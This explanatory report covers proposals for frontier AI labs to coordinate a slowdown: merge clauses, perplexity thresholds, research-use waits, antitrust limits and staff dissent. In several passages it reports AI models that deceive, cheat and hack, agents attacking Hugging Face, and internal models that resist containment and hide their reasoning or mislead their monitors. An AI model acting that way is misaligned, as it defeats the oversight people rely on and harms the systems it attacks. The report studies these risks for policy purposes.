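Labs also have to guess what their rivals think of them. Suppose Anthropic is 80 per cent sure that OpenAI prefers a joint pause, and 80 per cent sure that, if so, OpenAI trusts Anthropic enough to act on it. The chance that both are true is 64 per cent, just under two thirds. Doubts like these could lead both labs to race even though both would prefer to pause together, and each would take the other's racing as proof that its doubts were justified.

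### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, before it had a serious competitor with a similar mission, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that rival. It was worried about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

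OpenAI's charter says that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. This is often called the "merge and assist" clause. It doesn't require two labs to stop at the same moment, and the lab that gives up gets to help the winner, which is better for it than pausing alone. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was. The clause would work best between labs that trusted each other, and Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders.

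OpenAI has never publicly invoked its promise to stop and help another lab. According to press reports, its board did approach Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, but it did so because it had just dismissed Altman and needed somebody to run the company. Amodei declined. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says that five core principles guide its work. In his statement of those principles, Altman expects OpenAI to work with other labs at times on serious safety problems, which is a much weaker commitment than the promise.

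### The staff letter

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). People can support developing the means to slow down without agreeing on when to use them.

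A manager at one lab could see from the letter that many people at rival labs shared her worries, which should have raised her estimate of *q*. But the signatories were a minority of the labs' staff and did not control any lab's training schedule. They also addressed the US government rather than their employers, which may suggest they doubted that their own labs could safely slow down alone.

AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, spent most of a week working out how the government might do what the letter asked, and proposed four options.

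- **A temporary pause.** Companies could spend all their computing power on serving customers, for example, and none on improving frontier models.
- **Fixed shares of computing power.** At least 70 per cent might go to customers and 25 per cent to safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with a few exceptions, so that nobody would gain by disguising work on capabilities as safety.
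- **A ban on using new models for AI research.** Only models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, could help to develop their successors.
- **A ceiling on risk.** Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum.

AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best option if the government runs it well, because it would reward companies for using safer methods and not just for going slowly. The group also considers it the easiest option for a hostile government to abuse. It suggests, as an example, a limit of about 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. That limit is not cautious, since three companies at that level would together reach a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. The group chose it because it thinks an unrestrained race would be far worse.

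### Amodei's plan and Altman's agreement

At a staff meeting early that September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible.

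In 2023, when people first campaigned for a slowdown, Amodei thought it made little sense because he didn't know what anyone would do with the time. He writes that trying to make AI safe by studying the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could learn a lot from them. By then, he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

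He also said he had changed his mind that summer because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Altman answered, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. The two men had therefore agreed on the danger and the general remedy, but not on what to measure, where to set the limit or who would enforce it. The only step either had committed his company to was embedded evaluators.

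### A limit based on prediction errors

On 22 November OpenAI proposed something to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that perplexity, which OpenAI disclosed for its own models in the same post, is the best guide to AI progress. A model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

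−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives the main results of a test OpenAI ran on its models, using code from its own systems that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, which ran the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better). Below 0.8, OpenAI saw striking new abilities in hacking and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He thinks AI-assisted research could produce a rapid series of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027.

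Pachocki wants developers to set a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI better. He leaves the industry to decide what the limit should be. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), one possible condition for crossing it is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

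The measure doesn't capture gains from later stages of training or from teaching models to reason at length. Those gains made up most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz points out that the company's own graph puts the two models close together, though they came out almost three years apart. If the industry had adopted a limit just below GPT-4's score in 2023, OpenAI could apparently still have done nearly everything it did before late 2025. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again, so a limit might restrict the labs more now.

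Scores from different labs are also hard to compare, partly because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 bytes of code. One divides it into 250 tokens and has an average error of 0.8 per token, while the other divides it into 200 and has an average error of 1.0. The second looks worse, but both have a total error of 200 and predict the code equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring error per byte instead. Labs would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

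With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test and published the score, 0.819, which is in the same range as that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies divide text the same way, so the numbers are comparable. This is real cooperation between competitors, but Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's closest partners, and it endorsed the disclosure without committing to a limit.

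Anthropic hadn't published anything comparable. Mowshowitz called on the company to do so, or to explain what was wrong with the measure and name a better one. He acknowledged that securities law may have stopped it, because it had just listed its shares and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December. He also noted that Anthropic told investors in its listing documents that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A lawyer may have insisted on that sentence, but it could still lead OpenAI's leaders to doubt that Anthropic would slow down.

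### Two proposals on the same day

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development in general. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, not just before selling it, and a regulator could forbid the release of a dangerous model. Amodei says that only a law can make everyone comply.

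The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help develop more capable ones, and an agency could extend that wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen its wait over time, and that Amodei thinks even a short wait keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

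*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop. He had read the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after learning that Anthropic would wait 14 days. He assumes for the sake of argument that, once RSI takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the level that worries him. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six legal waits of 60 to 90 days to between 12 and 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei had said would make a great difference. By Amodei's standard, the legal wait might be long enough, but the voluntary one is much too short. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because a lab can keep working with its older models while it waits.

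Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Society could raise these limits as people became more capable and safety methods improved. They also want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. They would use perplexity, among other tests, to set the thresholds. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

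NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI complained of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI also said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". One would expect these complaints from a lab in a stag hunt, but a lab that wanted its competitors held back might also make them, and the statement alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

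### Why each lab prefers its own measure

Amodei's wait would limit how fast a lab can move from one model to the next, while OpenAI's thresholds would limit how capable a model can be. A country could adopt both, but each would burden some labs more than others. The table is a rough guess at which labs those are.

| Mechanism | What an inspector would have to check | Labs it would probably burden most |
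|---|---|---|
| Wait before new models assist research | Which models helped with which research | Those whose newest models speed up their research most |
| Limit on perplexity | Scores on a common text | Those with the strongest pretraining |
| Minimum share of computing power for customers | What each data centre is doing | Those with few paying customers |
| Ceiling on risk | How dangerous each company's plans are | Those whose safeguards the assessors distrust |

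Zarkesh likewise argues that competitive interests will influence every lab's preferences to some degree. Any mechanism will also face reasonable objections. Anthropic's staff may find it hard to tell, even privately, whether they dislike a measure because it is bad or because it would end their lead.

A lab can hold out for its own measure out of concern for safety. If its staff think the world is safer with them in front, they will see a rule that takes away their lead as a danger to everyone, and they might reject a workable agreement for that reason. A purely commercial company might have been easier to bargain with, because money could compensate it for losing its lead.

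Amodei's proposal also leaves a lot to interpretation. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work, and so which work is exempt from the 14-day wait. Anyone would find this hard to decide, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful as well. A complete halt in training would be easier to verify by checking a lab's data centres, but neither Amodei nor Altman has asked for one.

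### Antitrust law

Even if the labs settled on a measure, they might break the law by agreeing to it. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts usually rule an agreement to limit output illegal without considering the companies' reasons for it. A lab may pause on its own, but five labs that agree not to train larger models are agreeing not to compete on the quality of their main product.

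Good intentions may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings, and the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The law can also reach agreements to develop a technology slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled. (The carmakers stood accused of holding back a safeguard, whereas the labs would be holding back the hazard, but a lawyer would still find the case uncomfortable.)

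A court might treat an AI pause more leniently, especially if it were a technical safety standard developed through an open process, which the law tolerates much better. But nobody can be sure in advance, and the penalties include prison and triple damages. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". This legal risk probably helps explain why the labs have communicated through essays and published figures instead of signing a formal agreement.

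The government could remove the antitrust obstacle in several ways. Congress could order the labs to wait, so they would be obeying a law rather than making a deal. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence.

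A law would also help with trust, since a lab could rely on penalties as well as its rivals' good faith. But its success would then depend on the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expects that if only rich labs can afford to follow the rules, the rules will protect those labs from competition. Amodei's proposal is aimed at frontier developers, which weakens this second complaint, though any company hoping to become one would eventually have to comply.

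### China

If Chinese labs don't pause, a joint American pause adds less safety and gives up part of a lead. Suppose this lowers the value of pausing together in the table from 4 to 2.5. Racing alone, at 3, would then be the better option, so even American labs that trusted one another completely would be tempted to break the pause.

If China kept its present pace, delays totaling 12 to 18 months would use up the whole American lead, as Amodei estimates it. AI Futures Project doubts that China would keep that pace. Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models and may steal American methods, so if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy. Amodei also favors tighter export controls on chips. If these arguments are right, America can wait longer than its lead suggests, but nobody has tested how far Chinese progress depends on American progress.

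Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everybody. Such a pause would remove Amodei's objection about authoritarian states, but he would still believe that AI can bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. His answer matters because the case for a stag hunt depends on labs wanting a joint pause. Amodei has said only that he wants a slower race, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

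### Google, Meta and xAI

An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to pause would leave out three other large American developers. If a single defector can ruin a pause, a lab has to believe that all four of its rivals will join. If they decide independently, it needs to be just over 90 per cent sure that each will join to be two-thirds sure that all four will. The assumption that any defector can ruin a pause is too strict, since a laggard's defection does less harm than a leader's, but the calculation shows why confidence between two labs is not enough.

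Google has the strongest position of the three and had announced no comparable slowdown. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more on 9 November. Releases also provide little evidence about training, where a pause would matter most. But Google had not publicly offered to slow down on any terms, despite the early worries of Google DeepMind's founders.

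Meta's leaders seem to value the outcomes differently. In February 2025 the company promised to stop developing any system that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. That September, Zuckerberg said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too late for superintelligence was the bigger risk. Someone who thinks this way might prefer racing alone to a joint pause, and reassurance about the other labs would not change his choice, though inspection and penalties might.

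Elon Musk has feared an AI catastrophe at least as long as Altman has. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab stopped. Musk was already setting up xAI, which he announced that July. He may have been insincere or have concluded that nobody else would pause, in which case the table shows racing as his better choice.

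xAI's later conduct gave its rivals little reason to rely on its word. It missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety framework and published one that August, a month after it had released Grok 4 without the customary safety report. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the voluntary White House accord, but it does not set a limit on anyone's training. Mowshowitz doubts that even a legal duty to publish risk reports would constrain xAI or Meta if they decided to game it. He adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do the same.

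## What happens to disagreement among believers

Before a lab slows down, somebody inside it usually has to argue that it should. People who share a mission might find that argument hard to make or accept. Shared belief hasn't stopped staff at Anthropic and OpenAI from talking openly about how dangerous their work is. But there are few known cases of somebody who doubted the strategy changing what either company did.

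### How doubt fades without a ban

A lab that allows disagreement can still lose most of its doubters if they leave faster than other staff. As a made-up example, suppose a lab has 100 employees and 20 of them think its strategy is wrong. Each year 30 per cent of the doubters leave, but only 5 per cent of the others do. If the lab hires nobody, about 75 people remain after three years, and about 7 of them are doubters. The doubters' share has fallen from 20 to 9 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

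Anthropic does some of this sorting during hiring. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that all candidates have a culture interview with an employee, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. That question favours people who care about the goal, but they could still disagree about the strategy. However, one applicant told The Washington Post that the company had asked them to prepare by reading Amodei's essays on how AI might go well or badly. A candidate who finds those essays unconvincing will probably do worse in the interview, or withdraw.

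People who join then hear mostly one side. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, describes an experiment with about 60 residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado. Small groups from the same town discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the Boulder residents were more liberal on average and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even in anonymous answers, and members of each group agreed with one another more than before. Nobody had punished dissenters, but when a group leans one way, most of the arguments its members offer do too.

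Doubt is also harder for believers than for other employees. An engineer who decides that her company's soap is mediocre can keep making it with a clear conscience, but a researcher who decides that her lab makes the world more dangerous has to admit that she has contributed to the danger, as Zarkesh found after leaving Anthropic.

Still, silence is common in workplaces with no mission. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in ordinary industries such as finance and advertising for a 2003 paper, and 85 per cent remembered at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with their bosses. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers or complainers. So if some people at a lab keep quiet, that isn't evidence that its mission is the cause.

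### Bénabou's model of collective denial

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou examined when one person's refusal to face bad news makes others more likely to refuse too. The people in his model care about what will happen to them and also feel hope or dread beforehand, so explaining away a warning can make them feel better for a while.

In a simplified version, a team is working on a project worth *H* to each member if it is sound and *L* if it is not. A fraction *a* of this value comes from the member's own work and the rest from her colleagues' work. The effort of working lowers her payoff by *c*. The whole team has just seen a warning that the project is unsound. She can accept it or persuade herself that all is well, which lowers her payoff by *m* because of the psychological strain. The number *s* is the weight of feelings before the outcome relative to the outcome itself,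 and *D* is the share of her colleagues who are in denial.

1. If she accepts the warning, she stops working, but her colleagues in denial carry on. Their work is worth (1 − *a*)*DL* to her. She anticipates this and then experiences it, so her total is (1 + *s*)(1 − *a*)*DL*.
2. If she denies the warning, she looks forward to a success worth *H*, which gives her *sH*. She pays *c* and *m*, and in the end she gets [*a* + (1 − *a*)*D*]*L*.
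3. The advantage of denial is the second total minus the first, which simplifies to *sH* + *aL* − *c* − *m* − *s*(1 − *a*)*DL*.

Her colleagues' denial matters only through the last term. If *L* is positive, an unsound project is merely disappointing, and the term reduces the advantage because her colleagues' misguided work does her some good, which makes the truth easier to face. If *L* is negative, their work hurts her, and the more of them there are, the more frightening the truth becomes. Denial then spreads from one person to the next. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

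Suppose *H* is 10, *L* is −10, *a* is 0.1, *s* is 0.5, *c* is 0.5 and *m* is 5. The advantage of denial is then −1.5 + 4.5*D*, so she will deny the warning if more than a third of her colleagues do. The team can settle into two states. In one, everybody accepts the warning, stops and gets 0. In the other, everybody denies it and gets −10.5, but nobody wants to be the first to accept it, because anyone who accepts it alone gets −13.5.

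A researcher who resigns from a lab building unsafe AI still has to live with whatever her former colleagues build, whereas a banker who sees trouble coming can sell his shares and leave.

In Bénabou's model, if staff depend on a leader's decisions more than the leader depends on theirs, the leader's denial makes the truth harder for them to face, and the leader's realism makes it easier. Bénabou also finds that members of an organisation may want to protect people who report bad news before there is any to report, then prefer to silence them once it arrives. If he is right, a lab should set up its protections for critics while it has little to hide.

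Many people at AI labs say that AI could kill everyone. Their belief that the world is safer with their own lab in the race seems more exposed to wishful thinking than their beliefs about the danger. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and never look hard at whether her own work raises or lowers it. But outsiders can't use the model to tell whether people at a lab are thinking wishfully, since people with good reasons for the same belief would behave in much the same way.

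### Loyalty as a reason to argue

The economist Albert Hirschman thought loyalty could encourage dissent. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways members can respond to an organisation in decline. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. When exit is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have been the best critics. Loyalty keeps them there longer, and they have a reason to speak up because they want the organisation to recover.

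By Hirschman's reasoning, a shared mission could lead to more argument within a lab. A researcher who thinks the lab matters to the world's future will probably try to reverse a decision she dislikes, while one who works there only for the salary can move to another company. Hirschman added that objecting works best when leaders know the critic might leave.

If a researcher who believes in her lab's mission thinks things would get worse without her, every bad decision gives her another reason to stay, and her bosses can discount her threats to quit. Hirschman took an example from James Thomson, who had worked in the White House during the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war stayed on to be useful, and their colleagues came to treat each of them as the resident dissenter, listening politely and then carrying on as before. President Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, Bill Moyers,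 with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

Few people leave Anthropic. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of the company's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Anthropic's listing documents put its "regrettable attrition" at 1 per cent over the 12 months to September 2026, which the company credits to its culture, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's "Weird" Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026).

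The 1 per cent figure counts only departures that the company regrets, so it might leave out doubters whose managers were glad to see them go. Anthropic also grew from about 2,500 employees in February 2026 to 5,300 by late November, so more than half had been there for less than ten months and had had little time to lose faith. Many employees were waiting for shares to vest.

Low turnover suggests that Anthropic isn't driving out large numbers of doubters, but a lab full of loyal critics could have the same low turnover as one where everybody agrees. Telling them apart would require asking the staff. Amodei has said in an interview that Anthropic surveys its employees and that he writes replies to their concerns, but none of the four labs seems to have published a survey of whether staff feel free to criticise the strategy.

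### A junior doubter in 2022 and 2023

Ivan Vendrov had a junior role at Anthropic from October 2022 to the spring of 2023. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) warns that he wrote little down at the time, remembers the intense moments best, and has little idea what the company is like now. By his account, he was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI until a co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and added, "They trust me." He now thinks that was when he decided to join.

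Within weeks he doubted that the work served the mission, according to NDTV. The company was putting effort into commercial products such as automated customer support, which would pay for larger models and more research. He also questioned whether its approach to alignment would work for much more powerful systems. He argued with colleagues and recalls thinking that "the arguments are very persuasive, I can't win any of the arguments", and concluding that he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence.

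Vendrov was arguing about questions that his colleagues had discussed for years, and he treated each defeat as a sign of his own shortcomings, though nobody in this account told him to be quiet. Losing such an argument is weak evidence of being wrong, because the better-prepared side usually wins a debate, and at a lab that recruits believers, that side nearly always supports the strategy.

Vendrov grew unhappy at the lab, wrote in his journal that he didn't feel safe there, and left before any of his equity vested. In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), he blames a "fear-greed complex" that had paralysed him. According to NDTV, he also remembers brilliant colleagues, and leaders who could be receptive to criticism. After the office brought in a sushi chef as a treat, a co-founder complained on Slack the next day that this set the wrong tone because they weren't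 there to get rich, and said he would prefer rice and beans. The criticism was open, but it came from a founder and concerned an office perk.

### Amodei's essays and talks

Amodei takes a close interest in what his staff think. In a February 2026 interview, he said that he spends a third of his time, maybe 40 per cent, on keeping the culture good, and that a leader whose company hires people he trusts can be "entirely unfiltered" with them (Fortune, 2026).

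The Washington Post spoke to more than ten current and former employees for a November 2026 article on how Dario Amodei shares his views with Anthropic's staff. The details here come from Znews' Vietnamese account of that article, *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*. Twice a month Amodei addresses the whole company about AI, geopolitics and the future of society, and encourages people to discuss what he has said. Staff jokingly call these talks "Dario Vision Quests". He also circulates essays. Some outsiders who took part in conversations with Anthropic noticed that its employees often repeated his positions. Someone also told the newspaper that a recruiter, possibly joking, had described the culture interview to a rejected candidate as a test of willingness to join the "cult".

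It's hard to tell how much the talks change anyone's mind. Staff may repeat Amodei's views because he persuaded them, or because they read his essays and agreed before applying. People also tend to give outsiders the official position. Vendrov's experience suggests that discussion can be sincere and still favour one side. The chief executive also has more practice at defending his strategy than anyone else in the room.

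If many people get their opinions from one man, their agreement adds little evidence that he is right. Suppose each of 101 employees has a 60 per cent chance of judging a question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all adopt the chief executive's answer, and he is no better a judge than they are, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, but the vote is unanimous and everybody feels more certain. Colleagues are never fully independent, so a real company will fall somewhere between these figures.

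In Bénabou's terms, Amodei's talks may help staff face the danger. According to Znews, he wrote in a 2022 internal memo that there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently set it back. A leader who says this makes the subject easy to raise. But the talks also give staff a reason to think that Anthropic must stay at the frontier, and the memo doesn't make that belief easier to question.

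Anthropic has combined candour inside the company with strict secrecy towards outsiders. According to a former employee, the company investigated who had leaked Amodei's views on taking money from the Middle East, then dismissed the person it identified. Anthropic declined to comment. Most companies would punish such a leak, and people probably speak more freely in a meeting if they don't expect to read about it later. But secrecy also means that employees who lose an argument internally can't take it elsewhere unless they resign.

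### Leike leaves OpenAI

Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

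As head of the team, Leike knew better than almost anyone what it had asked for and received. He also had an interest in the outcome, since team leaders want more resources, and about two weeks later he joined Anthropic to do similar work. But Fortune reported that month, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share.

Leike's dissent from within OpenAI apparently failed. When he resigned, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Eleven days after Leike published his criticism, OpenAI announced a safety committee of its board, with Altman as a member. But it had already dissolved the Superalignment team and moved the remaining members elsewhere, and it didn't bring the team back.

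Leike's move also shows how one departure can make two companies more uniform. OpenAI lost a senior critic of its priorities, while Anthropic gained someone who had just given up on its main rival and could confirm from experience what Anthropic's staff already thought of OpenAI.

### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (HCAMag, 2026) reports that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were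 "locked in a race to get there first".

Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) describes an employee who left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He says he never saw Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that colleagues sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing on. After only four months there, he can't say much about how the company usually behaves. But he is more believable on the rest because he admitted that he had seen no compromise, which an embittered employee would probably have left out.

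His post had more than 115 million views within days, and two colleagues who were staying in their jobs publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to worry more, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

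Few companies preparing to sell shares would let two team leaders say such things. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei himself to tone down his warnings. The posts may also have encouraged others. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines in a group whose other members had secretly agreed to give wrong answers. They went along with the group about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer.

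However, Hubinger only partly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", and he stayed. He was confirming what the company already says about the danger, whereas Coxon was the only one of the three who rejected the decision to keep building, and the only one who left.

A writer in Fortune (2026) noticed that Coxon's resignation had reached a group chat of reporters who never cover technology, but complained that Coxon had offered too little evidence for his claims. Amodei published his first call to slow down within a week of the resignation, but he cited the speed of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons. Anthropic had also invited METR to examine its data before Coxon left. The resignation may have affected the timing or tone of Amodei's call, but no public evidence shows that it changed a decision.

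### The argument over whether to keep training

By late November, people still working at the labs were questioning the strategy itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside both companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had become hard to contain in tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

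Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable. Others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some said the companies should stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Mills's sources still worked at the labs when they said training should stop, which is the best evidence against the idea that believers stop disagreeing. They were rejecting the strategy of staying at the frontier. Their complaints about complacent executives also seem to conflict with Marks's remark that senior people worry most. He may have been thinking of senior researchers rather than executives, or leaders may worry a great deal and still seem complacent to someone who wants them to stop.

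The article has limits. Two dozen people would make up less than half a per cent of Anthropic's workforce alone, and some of the sources worked at neither company. Mills doesn't say how many wanted training to stop, or how the two labs compared. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* points out that she names none of the employees. They may have feared for their careers, or they may only have been following confidentiality rules. Congressman Greg Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly.

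OpenAI replied to Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model. Anthropic thus agreed with part of the critics' case. Holding back releases would not be enough, because a model that breaks out during a test can do harm before the company releases it, as the summer's incidents showed.

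### What gives critics a hold on their leaders

A stated mission helps dissenters because they can accuse their leaders of going against it. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the letter quoted the company's old motto, "Don't be evil". About a dozen people resigned. That June Google decided to let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

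In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed another letter, which cited the same principles and asked the company to drop its military customers. According to TIME, staff said months later that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons, which shows that leaders can also drop a standard they find inconvenient.

Critics can make more use of a promise when it is specific. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises one critic's case that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then released models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. An impression is easier to dispute than Anthropic's written promise to pause, which any employee could have quoted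 in a meeting. Since February 2026, an employee who wants a pause has instead had to argue from "Put the mission first", which can be used to argue for or against one.

### Whether dissent changed decisions

Dissent seems to have failed in one case at Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who reportedly objected to changes in the company's safety policy, resigned on 9 February 2026. Axios' *AI+* (2026) noted that he was leaving partly to write poetry. Anthropic published the weaker policy 15 days after he resigned.

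A lab can let its staff disagree openly and still ignore them when it makes decisions. Meta is a clear example, though its case has nothing to do with a shared mission. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said publicly for years that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. The company kept spending billions on them, and in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving.

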